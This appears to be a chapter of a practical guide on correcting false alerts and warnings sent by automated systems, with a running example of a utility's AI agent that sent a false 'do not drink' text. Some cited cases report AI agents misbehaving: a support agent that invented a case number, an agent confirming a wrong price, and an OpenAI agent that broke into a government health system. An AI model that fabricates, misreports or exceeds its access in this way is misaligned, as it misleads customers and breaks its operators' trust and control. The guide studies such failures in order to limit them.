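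| A warning went out after the danger had ended | Your tap water is safe. The problem on Mill Street ended on May 4. |
| A true warning went out twice | Our texts at 2 PM and 2:20 PM are the same warning. Keep following it. |

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reassure people who are in danger, or fail to warn them. The correction is then a warning, so the research on warnings applies. Sutton recommends naming the hazard and its consequences, the place, the time, the protective action and the sender. In an experiment with 973 New Yorkers, she and her colleagues compared incomplete and complete alerts in the usual official style with complete alerts built from a lexicon of standard phrases. The lexicon alerts improved people's understanding, their belief that the hazard was serious, and their confidence that they could protect themselves, but did not make it easier to decide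 what to do. A replication with 1,676 people in five other US cities again favoured the lexicon alerts over the usual style.

If the utility had wrongly told customers that contaminated water was safe, its correction should open with "Do NOT drink your tap water" before mentioning the earlier text. Caution helps here, because someone who is only half convinced will probably not drink the water.

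## Getting the correction to everyone who received the error

Even a well-worded correction does nothing for a household that never reads it. Suppose nobody stopped the utility's false text, so all 200,000 households received it, and suppose for simplicity that all of them believed it. Let r be the share of households that read the correction, and p the share of those readers who then change course and drink from the tap. The number still misled is

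200,000 × (1 − r × p)

| Correction | r | p | Households still misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 104,000 |
| Better wording | 60% | 90% | 92,000 |
| Perfect wording | 60% | 100% | 80,000 |
| Better reach | 95% | 80% | 48,000 |

These figures are invented, and they favour reach partly because it rises by 35 points while better wording adds only 10 points of persuasion. The gap is smaller per point. From the starting row, one more point of reach corrects the error for 1,600 households, compared with 1,200 for one more point of persuasion. But reach usually has more room to grow, because an operator can raise it by sending again or adding a channel, whereas experiments on wording found only small differences between competent formats.

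### Why corrections reach fewer people

Senders often correct an error in a different place from where they made it, as NHK did when it corrected its app alert on a website. Someone who got the warning on a phone has no particular reason to check the website.

Most people see a correction texted at 2 p.m. within the hour, but many will not see one sent at 11 p.m. until the next morning. Other recipients have muted or blocked the sender, some of them because of the error. A customer annoyed by the false text may reply "STOP", and many texting services will then block all further texts to that customer, including the correction.

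Forwarded copies are even harder to correct, because the sender has no list of who holds them. If one household in ten forwarded the false text to two people outside the utility's list, 40,000 people would have a copy and none would get the correction directly. A screenshot shows the utility's name and the warning, but not that the utility has withdrawn it.

Organisations also have a motive to correct quietly. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) used simulated Twitter feeds and found that a news outlet's retraction made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet.

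Water suppliers regularly issue warnings and later lift them, so they have some experience with the problem of reaching everyone. When a natural disaster cut off the tap water in Gloucestershire, England, the authorities delivered leaflets to every household as the advice changed from "do not drink" to "boil" to "safe". *Communication, perception and behaviour during a natural disaster*, a postal survey, found that only about 40% of people used the leaflets for information. Local radio was a source for more people, with 61% hearing about the first notice that way and 57% about the last.

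*Does the public receive and adhere to boil water advisory recommendations?* reports similar results from a 2007 survey in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. About half of the participants learned from the radio that a boil-water advisory had begun, and about half learned from the radio that it had ended. For flyers, the figures were 13.4% and 9.4%. The 340 people who described how they learned of the end named 468 sources, or about 1.4 each, so many probably heard from only one.

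Texts would probably do better today than leaflets did then, but some people who receive a text won't read it. *Compliance with water advisories after water outages in Norway* found that some residents who had received an advisory were unaware of it, although compliance with the advice was high. A delivery report therefore gives only an upper limit on r.

Not everyone who hears a message acts on it. *Communication about environmental health risks*, a systematic review, describes a community with a *Salmonella* outbreak in which 31% of residents drank unboiled water after hearing the order to boil it. Forgetting was the most common reason (44%), ahead of not believing the order (25%). The order was a true warning, so these figures apply only loosely to corrections, but an evening reminder still seems worthwhile.

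### How slowly corrections travel on social platforms

The best measurements of delay come from Community Notes, the system X uses to correct misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues followed 237,677 posts on X that had at least one proposed community note. They matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposts changed afterwards. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 62% on average, and the reduction grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. Reposts in the two groups followed the same trend before the notes appeared, which makes it more credible that the notes caused the drop.

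But most of the spread had already happened by the time a note appeared. Posts received half of their first 36 hours of reposts within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites earlier research showing that notes have typically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note prevents 62% of the remaining fifth, it prevents about 12% of the total. This estimate is rough because the 62% counts reposts and the 80% counts all engagement. It also applies only to posts that get a visible note, and X displayed 10.1% of the notes in the Chuai study.

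Later work has found delays of the same order. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of six to seven hours before anyone wrote a note, and another six to seven before raters reached a verdict on it.

AI has sped up the writing of Community Notes on X. The company has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and the number of notes displayed each day has since grown by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

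People still decide which notes appear, and their attention is the bottleneck. Laprevotte identified notes that were rated well enough to display but had too few ratings. Of the older ones, 44% received no more ratings after their first day. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger than those of notes X has already accepted. In a replay of past data, this would have shown notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a small gain against a wait of 15 hours or more.

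An organisation that corrects its own post can skip most of this wait, because it doesn't need strangers to agree that it was wrong. The utility should attach the correction to its original post if the platform allows it. On Meta's platforms, a Community Note appears on reshares of a post as well as on the post itself, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. The University of Rochester reports that public notes make authors more likely to delete a misleading post, and to delete it sooner, but people who have already read the post won't learn what was wrong from its deletion.

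### Telling the people who already saw it

A correction note on a post mainly protects people who haven't seen the post yet. Someone has to notify earlier readers directly, and on a social platform only the operator knows who they are. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) treats the choice of whom to notify as one of the main design decisions for any system that sends these notices.

X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post, but only after its note has been visible for 24 hours. With the median delay Chuai and colleagues measured, the notice would arrive about 42 hours after the post. In July 2026 Elon Musk said X would start sending these notices as chat messages, which are harder to ignore (Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026)). Meta notifies "some people" who engaged with a post, including those who reposted it, commented on it or asked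 for a note. Someone who read the false warning and drove to the shop without engaging with the post would probably get no notice from either company.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these notices work. The 2025 review *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* reported no known tested intervention that corrects people after they have seen misinformation on a real platform. The nearest evidence comes from simulated Facebook feeds. In experiments described in George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation*, fact-checks placed above a copy of the false story reduced belief in it. TIME reported a similar experiment in which people who saw a correction were 49.4% less likely to believe the false claim. The researchers showed the correction to everyone in the group, so the result is evidence about p but not r.

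The utility is better placed than X to correct its texts because it has the phone number of every household it misled. It should use that list before considering any post.

### A false headline and the systems that copied it

Software also reads mass messages. News feeds copy them, search engines summarise them, AI agents look them up, and trading programs can act on a headline in a fraction of a second. A correction texted to a customer list does not reach any of these systems.

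A false report about US tariffs on Monday 7 April 2025 shows how an error spreads from one source to the next, although it began with a human misreading. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. At about 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, with some 1,100 followers, posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. Two minutes later "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. CNBC put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story that credited CNBC (Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025)).

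The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had opened down 4.7% and swung to a gain of 3.4%. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, it gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The White House denied the report of a tariff pause, and by 10:41 the index had lost $2.5 trillion. It ended the day down 0.2%. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), the swing had little precedent in market history.

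The false headline probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the ten-minute gain starts three minutes before the first known post. It is also unclear how much of the buying came from trading programs. But the reversal after the denial is hard to explain without the headline. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, which is many times faster than a typical Community Note. By then, anyone who had bought at the top and sold at the bottom had already lost money.

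The relays also seemed to confirm one another. Reuters relied on CNBC, CNBC's banner repeated a claim circulating on X, and the person behind the Walter Bloomberg account named Reuters as the source. An AI agent that checked the claim on three sites would have counted three confirmations of one mistake, much as ShakeAlert counted three stations on one broken link. A correction at the source may also not be enough, because each relay has its own copy of the error. The Walter Bloomberg account deleted its post and Reuters withdrew its story, but each had to act separately.

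### When the organisation's own systems repeat the error

In July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed its customers about a price rise of a few dollars. Because of a typo, one customer's email gave the new price of a bamboo-paper subscription as $69.50 for 24 rolls. The customer had been paying $66 for 48 rolls, and the correct new price was $69.50 for the same 48. The price per roll was rising from $1.38 to $1.45, but the typo made it look like $2.90.

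When the customer wrote back to ask, the company's AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls at $69.50 and apologised for "unclear messaging" (CXM World, *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*). After the Australian outlet SmartCompany reported the exchange, the company said it had shut the agent down immediately and emailed the customer a correction (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*).

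The published accounts don't explain why the agent confirmed the price. It may have looked up a record with the same typo or relied on the company's own email. Either way, the customer was right to check with the sender, but came away more misled. The public record describes one affected customer, so the case shows only that this can happen. The University of Sydney (2026) reported that tests of Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths, also found pricing errors on basic items.

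Complaining to an agent may not alert a person either. Mitchell describes how, in April 2026, Meta's support agent told a Facebook user it was passing his request to a human and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the agent admitted it had made the number up. A utility that counts on customers to report errors should therefore use ordinary software, rather than the agent's judgment, to forward any message that disputes a warning to a person.

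A school in Baltimore County, Maryland, had the opposite problem. Its staff withdrew a false alert almost at once, but the withdrawal did not stop someone from acting on the alert. The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025 it mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun at Kenwood High School. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* reproduces the official timeline:

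| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three safety officials review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner. They found the empty bag.

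The school system says that other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness". Its spokesperson also acknowledged that the principal did not at first know about the cancellation, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Both statements can be true if the cancellation arrived as a separate notice that she had not seen. The failure is more striking because the alert went to a small group of staff and not to the public. Everyone who needed the cancellation worked with the same system, yet one of them still acted on the alert 11 minutes after the review.

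The school system responded by adding reminders to annual safety training and having principals contact a senior safety official with any concerns, The Baltimore Banner reported. That helps if people remember the training under stress, but a software change would be more dependable. The old alert should show "CANCELLED" across the image when opened, and anyone who reports an alert to the police should have to give its current status. Police arrived at Kenwood in response to a report of an armed person, with nothing in the published description to show that it came from a camera system and that three people had dismissed it.

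These two cases support sending the correction to an organisation's own agents, and to the staff who answer the public, before sending it to the public. If 2% of the utility's households reply to the correction with questions, the utility will receive 4,000 questions within minutes, and an agent still working from the old record could confirm the false warning to each of those households under the utility's name.

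### Working through the list

For the utility, the work goes in this order, which is based on the cases above and on reasoning because nobody appears to have tested it.

1. **Update the agents and the staff who take calls.** Someone corrects the water-quality record, then asks each agent "Can I drink the tap water?" If an agent doesn't answer yes within a minute, the operator switches it off and routes its questions to a recorded message.
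2. **Send the correction to the saved recipient list.** It goes through the same channel and under the same sender name as the error.
3. **Add wider channels.** These include local radio, television, the website banner and social media.
4. **Contact whoever passed the error on.** They include newsrooms, the county, landlords' groups and the operators of any feed that copied the warning.
5. **Publish a standing web page.** It stays up after the other channels have moved on.
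6. **Count who is still missing.** The utility tries each of them again by another route.

Adding the correction to the agents' files is not enough if the false text stays beside it. A customer's question about a "do not drink" warning resembles the false text more than the correction, so an agent searching its files might retrieve the false text. One field should hold the current status, such as "safe as of 14:07; warning 0172 was false", and ordinary software should insert it into every answer about drinking water. An agent that can't be corrected within one minute should be switched off, which takes seconds, so that it doesn't delay the public correction.

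Using wider channels can do harm. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021), which modelled the effect of a Twitter rumour on sales, warns that corrections can add to the disruption when they reach people who never saw the rumour. It suggests that only people who have seen the false claim should pass the correction on. Earlier experiments found no evidence that fact-checks make new readers believe the false claim, but people who don't believe a rumour can still rush to buy bottled water because they expect their neighbours to empty the shelves.

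How widely to send the correction therefore depends on how far the error spread. If the utility stopped the send at 60,000 households, it should text those households first and go on the radio only if calls show that the warning has spread beyond them. If all 200,000 households received the false text, a radio announcement will alarm hardly anyone new, so it should go out at the same time as the correction text.

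People who forwarded the warning can send the correction to people the utility can't reach. The utility could add "Please pass this on" to its correction, though that would leave no room for an apology. Newsrooms need the exact words to withdraw and the reference number of the false text. The utility should ask them to run the correction where they ran the warning. Feeds need a new entry that refers to the old one.

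If the warning appeared online, the correction page should use the same web address. It should open with the current status and date, and quote the false text once, marked as wrong, so that people who search for words from a screenshot of the warning find the correction. The page should stay up for months. That evening and again the next day, staff should ask the main search engines and chatbots whether the city's water is safe, and report any answer that repeats the warning. Nobody seems to have measured how long AI summaries keep repeating a withdrawn alert.

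The count starts with the sending service's log. Suppose it shows these results an hour after the correction:

| Result | Households | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 186,000 | Evening reminder |
| Phone switched off | 8,000 | The network keeps trying; automated call to a second number |
| Replied "STOP" after the false text | 4,000 | Call, email or letter |
| Number failed | 2,000 | Email or letter |

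According to the log, the correction has not reached 14,000 households. At the speed of Sonoma County's exercise, calling all of them would take about nine minutes. The utility should settle in advance whether it may legally call people who have opted out of its texts, because staff won't be able to answer that question during an incident.

The log cannot show how many of the 186,000 read the correction or believed it. The utility could estimate this by phoning 400 households chosen at random from the original list and asking whether their tap water is safe to drink. If 60 say no, about 15% of households are still misled, probably between 23,000 and 37,000. The number could be higher, since people who ignore calls from unknown numbers may also ignore texts. The callers could also ask whether the household saw the correction, because those that missed it need another channel, while those that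 saw it and still doubt the water need a better explanation.

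## Apologising, making amends and keeping people's trust

By 14:08 the utility has told 60,000 households that their tap water is safe. The correction has room for a 31-character apology, but not for an explanation of how software sent a health warning that nobody had checked. That evening the utility still has to decide how much to admit, who should say it, whom to repay and which authorities to call. Experiments can help with the first two decisions, though most asked volunteers to imagine a failure by an invented company.

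### What the standard advice is worth

The CDC teaches officials an approach called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC). ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)* lists six principles, starting with "be first", "be right" and "be credible". Being first matters because people often keep preferring the source that reached them first. After a false alert, this works against the sender because its first message was wrong.

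The CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* tells officials not to over-reassure people, to admit what they don't know and to describe how they will find out. That advice is more useful while the utility is still checking its warning than when it issues the correction, because by then a chemist has read the laboratory's report and people want to be told plainly that they are safe.

CDC's *Crisis & Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) Manual*, whose chapters date from 2014 to 2019, calls its framework evidence-based. The principles come from past emergencies and from research on parts of the problem. Nobody appears to have compared agencies that follow the whole approach with agencies that don't, so it is best treated as advice from experienced people.

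According to W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, a crisis damages an organisation's reputation to the extent that people hold it responsible, and its response should match that level of responsibility. An organisation that is itself a victim, for example of a false rumour, can deny the claim. After an accident, it can explain that it meant no harm. When people think it could have prevented the harm, it should apologise fully and compensate those harmed. A similar crisis in the past, or a poor reputation, calls for a stronger response. In every case, the organisation should first tell people how to protect themselves.

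Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsibility people assigned to an organisation, the worse they thought of it (a correlation of −0.54). The choice of response had a much weaker link with reputation (0.23). Squaring the correlations, responsibility is associated with roughly 29% of the variation in reputation and the response with roughly 5%. Coombs is probably right about what damages a reputation, but an organisation can't repair much of the damage by choosing its words well.

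Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011) reviewed 51 articles on crisis responses and found that the field concentrated on reputation and neglected instructions on what people should do. This research gives operators who want to reduce harm little guidance on refunds or injuries.

Mistakes by AI agents are also hard to place in Coombs's categories. He says people assign little responsibility for accidents caused by technical error and a great deal for those caused by human error. Misreading a unit sounds like a technical error, but a person let the agent send safety warnings from the account it used for repair notices, and nobody required a check. Customers will decide for themselves which kind of accident it was, and the utility should plan for the harsher judgment. Coombs warns that a full apology for a minor accident costs more, brings no extra benefit and can make people think the problem is worse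 than it is, but this accident was not minor, because the warning sent thousands of people to the shops.

### Admitting the fault before someone else finds it

Crisis researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation discloses its own fault before a journalist or critic does. The utility can't hide its false text, but it could keep quiet about the fact that an AI agent sent it and that the software had no check for safety warnings.

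Experiments support disclosure, with exceptions. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found that people's trust and intention to buy held up better when a company revealed a problem itself. This advantage remained when the problem was a moral failing but disappeared when it was a harmful product. In *Softening the blow* (2014), disclosure helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosure worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them.

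A false water warning is more like a harmful product than a moral failing, so disclosing the cause may not win the utility any trust. But concealing the cause could turn the error into a moral failing. Cursor's customers worked out that "Sam" was a bot, and the deception angered them as much as the wrong policy did. In experiments with doctors and politicians, people who explained how they had realised their mistake seemed more trustworthy, though not more expert. The utility could easily do the same by saying that its own chemist found the error when comparing the text with the laboratory's report.

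### Whether to blame the AI

Some evidence favours attributing the error to the software. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) reported that people react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm made the mistake than when a person did. The public has had five more years of experience with AI since then and may no longer be as lenient.

More recent experiments suggest that blame depends on how much the AI seemed to decide for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system steals from bank accounts. When the user had ordered the theft, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose theft itself, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. In a further experiment, participants also judged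 the AI's developer to be an important cause, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in all, about a bank employee who handled loans with a partner. Either of them could have caused a harmful mistake. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they had to imagine being the employee. They seemed to think that the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

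The two findings are compatible because Carro and Lagnado told people exactly what the AI had chosen to do, while Nyilasy's team left the cause open. If the utility says that its agent sent the text alone, customers will probably blame the agent and whoever set it up. If the duty chemist approved the text, they may blame the chemist more than if a colleague had written it. An operator should expect this and avoid naming the approver, who may have had only thirty seconds to check the text on a poor screen.

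Blaming the AI also leaves open who should pay damages, because software can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had harmed someone, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. By analogy, if a utility tells customers "the AI did it", some people may conclude that those who rushed out for bottled water should have known better.

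In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that an AI system's error made people distrust other AI systems more than a person's error made them distrust other people. The utility's customers could therefore lose trust in its billing assistant after an erroneous text, even though the assistant had no part in sending it.

Denying responsibility has the weakest support. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, reports that most studies favour accepting the blame and that denial repaired trust less well than most alternatives. It notes an exception for agents that seemed like machines, which did better when they pointed to an outside cause. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes an experiment by Sera Choi about a recruiting tool biased towards men, in which denial did worst, while an apology and an excuse did about equally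 well.

*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) offers the best case for shifting blame. In its experiment, 586 Americans were told that an airline's chatbot had failed and that the airline blamed its customers. When news reports had blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developer, the airline's reputation averaged 3.46 out of 7 if its reply was cold and 4.29 if it expressed understanding. But no group read an apology, so the experiment shows only that a sympathetic denial is better than a cold one. The utility has nobody else to blame anyway, because its customers only read a text.

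Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. The utility can therefore truthfully name the cause without shifting responsibility to the system: "Our automated system misread a laboratory report, and we let it send warnings that nobody had checked."

### Who should apologise

Several experiments kept the apology the same and changed only its stated author. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (Lim, Hong and Schneider, 2025) reports that 464 participants found an apology more sincere when they believed a person had written it, though a warm tone narrowed the gap. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes a similar test with a release about contaminated chocolate. Readers trusted the company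 more when they thought a person had written the release, but it made no difference whether the release apologised, expressed sympathy or simply gave information. The researchers had written every version, so the difference in trust came entirely from the label.

Fürst, Trißler and colleagues (2025), in *Service recovery by AI or human agents*, ran three experiments with simulated customer chats. Participants preferred a person when the company was at fault or when they were receiving an apology. They preferred an AI when the mistake was their own or when they were getting an explanation or a refund. This suggests the utility could have a manager apologise and software issue refunds.

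Having a model write the apology is risky, even if a manager signs it. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, showed people replies to food-delivery complaints before and after revealing who had written them. In emotional cases, people who learned that an AI had written a sympathetic reply thought the sympathy was fake. Vanderbilt University got the same reaction in February 2023, when one of its offices emailed students about a mass shooting at another university, with a line at the bottom crediting ChatGPT, and then had to apologise for the email.

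*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), however, reports that a chatbot kept more of its users' trust when it corrected its own mistake than when another source did, because people took the admission as a sign of honesty. If a support bot has given one customer a wrong answer, it can reasonably correct itself in the same thread once ordinary software has confirmed the right answer. The finding may not apply to a household that received an unexpected warning, because the study's users were in a conversation with the chatbot, while the household has no conversation with the agent and may not know that it exists.

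*Crisis leadership*, an analysis of more than 30 crises, concludes that the chief executive should step in to revise earlier statements or when people question the organisation's integrity. A false warning needs revising, so the utility's general manager should sign the apology. The correction must not wait for that signature, because such waits can cause delays like the one in Hawaii, where the governor's denial was held up because he did not know his password.

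The apology could go out at six o'clock that evening, by email and on the correction page:

> At 2 PM today we told 60,000 households not to drink their tap water. The water was safe. Our automated system misread a laboratory report, and we had let it send warnings that nobody checked. That was our mistake, and I am sorry. The system can no longer send warnings. If you bought water because of our text, reply WATER to that text and we will take $10 off your bill. If you were hurt or lost income, call 555-0101 and a person will answer. Ruth Petersen, General Manager

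The promise that the system can no longer send warnings must already be true when the email goes out. A second false warning after that would look like carelessness or a lie, and Coombs's theory predicts that people will judge a repeated crisis much more harshly.

### Refunds, promises and injuries

In the worked example, a prompt correction leaves 12,000 households that bought $10 of bottled water each, a total of $120,000. The utility knows who received the text but not who went shopping. With invented claim rates, its options look like this:

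| Scheme | Cost to the utility | Average repaid to each household that bought water |
|---|---|---|
| $10 credit to all 60,000 households | $600,000 | $10 |
| $2 credit to all 60,000 households | $120,000 | $2 |
| $10 on request with a receipt; 20% of buyers claim | $24,000 | $2 |
| $10 for a one-word reply; 70% of buyers and 5% of the others claim | $108,000 | $7 |

Crediting everyone who sends the one-word reply gives $24,000 to people who bought nothing, but most of the money goes to people who did buy something. Requiring a receipt would save the utility $84,000, mainly because fewer buyers would be reimbursed. Software should limit the credit to one per household on the saved recipient list, because the utility doesn't want an agent negotiating refunds a few hours after the error.

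A wrong message can also contain a promise. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and offered a C$200 voucher.

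In February 2024 British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, over a false promise made by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called a remarkable submission. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning is not specific to chatbots. If an agent emailed the same false promise to a large list and 20,000 people relied on it, damages at the same rate would come to about C$13 million.

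Companies do not have to honour every mistake. In a Singapore case from 2004, an employee accidentally loaded a training template onto a shop's live website, which then offered a printer worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was an error. The two cases suggest a workable rule, though local law may differ. The company honours the offer for anyone who reasonably believed it and acted before the correction reached them, and declines it for anyone who must have seen that it was wrong. Where the law is unclear and the sums are small, paying is usually cheaper than disputing the claims.

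A $10 average can hide the customers the message hurt most, such as a café that threw away a day's food, a dialysis patient who missed a session or someone who crashed on the way to the shop. A man who had a heart attack after the Hawaii alert sued the state. Customers harmed this badly may not reply to a text about bill credits. The utility should phone its medically vulnerable customers and the clinics and care homes it supplies, and give each serious case to one employee who can authorise payments.

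Lawyers often worry that an apology will serve as an admission in court. Some places have removed that risk, including British Columbia, whose Apology Act of 2006 prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. Evidence from hospitals also suggests that openness need not bring more lawsuits. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop.

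### Who else must be told

In July 2018, six months after the false alert in Hawaii, the FCC required US broadcasters and cable companies to email it within 24 hours of discovering that they had transmitted a false emergency alert. In *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2018), it also asked whether to require reports within five minutes, and proposed adding its Hawaii recommendations on corrections to state plans. In 2021 it encouraged, but did not require, FEMA and state and local governments to report false alerts.

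Other organisations could copy two features of the rule. The deadline runs from when the sender discovers the error, so a company can't postpone its report until it has finished investigating, and the report need only include the details the sender has. The rule's main weakness is that it places the duty to report on the stations that relayed the alert instead of the agency that wrote it. In Hawaii, the duty would have fallen on the broadcasters, not the emergency management agency.

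Other duties depend on the kind of harm:

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert on US television or radio | Station or cable company | FCC | 24 hours from discovery |
| Breach of personal data, under the EU's data protection regulation | The organisation that controls the data | National data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people |
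| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system, under the EU's AI Act | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest or gravest incidents |
| Critical safety incident, under California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The developer of the AI model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

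The European deadlines may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours to report data breaches, requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, and postponing most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Operators should check which rules are in force before they write procedures based on them.

The utility's false text would probably trigger none of these duties, because it went by ordinary text message, exposed no personal data and injured nobody directly, and a customer-messaging agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. If the agent had instead put 5,000 customers' addresses in the "To" line of an email, the data rules would probably apply. The EU's data rule is the only one in the table that requires anyone to tell the affected people. Whether or not a law requires it, the utility should tell its drinking-water regulator and the county health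 department the same day, because both will get calls about the warning. *Attributional ambiguity in AI-mediated harm*, a survey of 705 people, found that the public may forgive an organisation and still want tighter regulation of AI, so an apology to customers won't end regulators' interest.

Two cases from 2026 show how late disclosure can damage trust. The Philadelphia police called Anthropic's 81-day delay in reporting the false homicide tip unacceptable, even though no detective had seen it. If one had, detectives could have spent that time looking for someone who did not exist. An OpenAI agent also broke into a health statistics system run by the Australian government. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the company found out in mid-August and told the government on 10 September. No individual patient records were exposed, but the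 late notice and the email's breezy tone became news. Either company could have sent a one-paragraph report within 24 hours with almost no effort.

### Whether people ignore the next warning

The most common worry after a false alarm is that people will ignore a real one. After Washington State's false tsunami sirens, OPB quoted Ilwaco council member Matt Lessnau as saying that faith in the system had been shaken. The state accepted blame within a day, but nobody has measured whether that helped.

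Tornado warnings provide the best data because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for tornado strength and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

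JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to each county's warning record. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

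Simmons and Sutter counted real deaths but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their data did not capture. Lim, Liu and Egnoto asked about behaviour directly, but people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) does not fully agree with either study. It found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act, although their own estimates of the false-alarm rate did not track the real one. Perhaps repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond even when they do not keep count.

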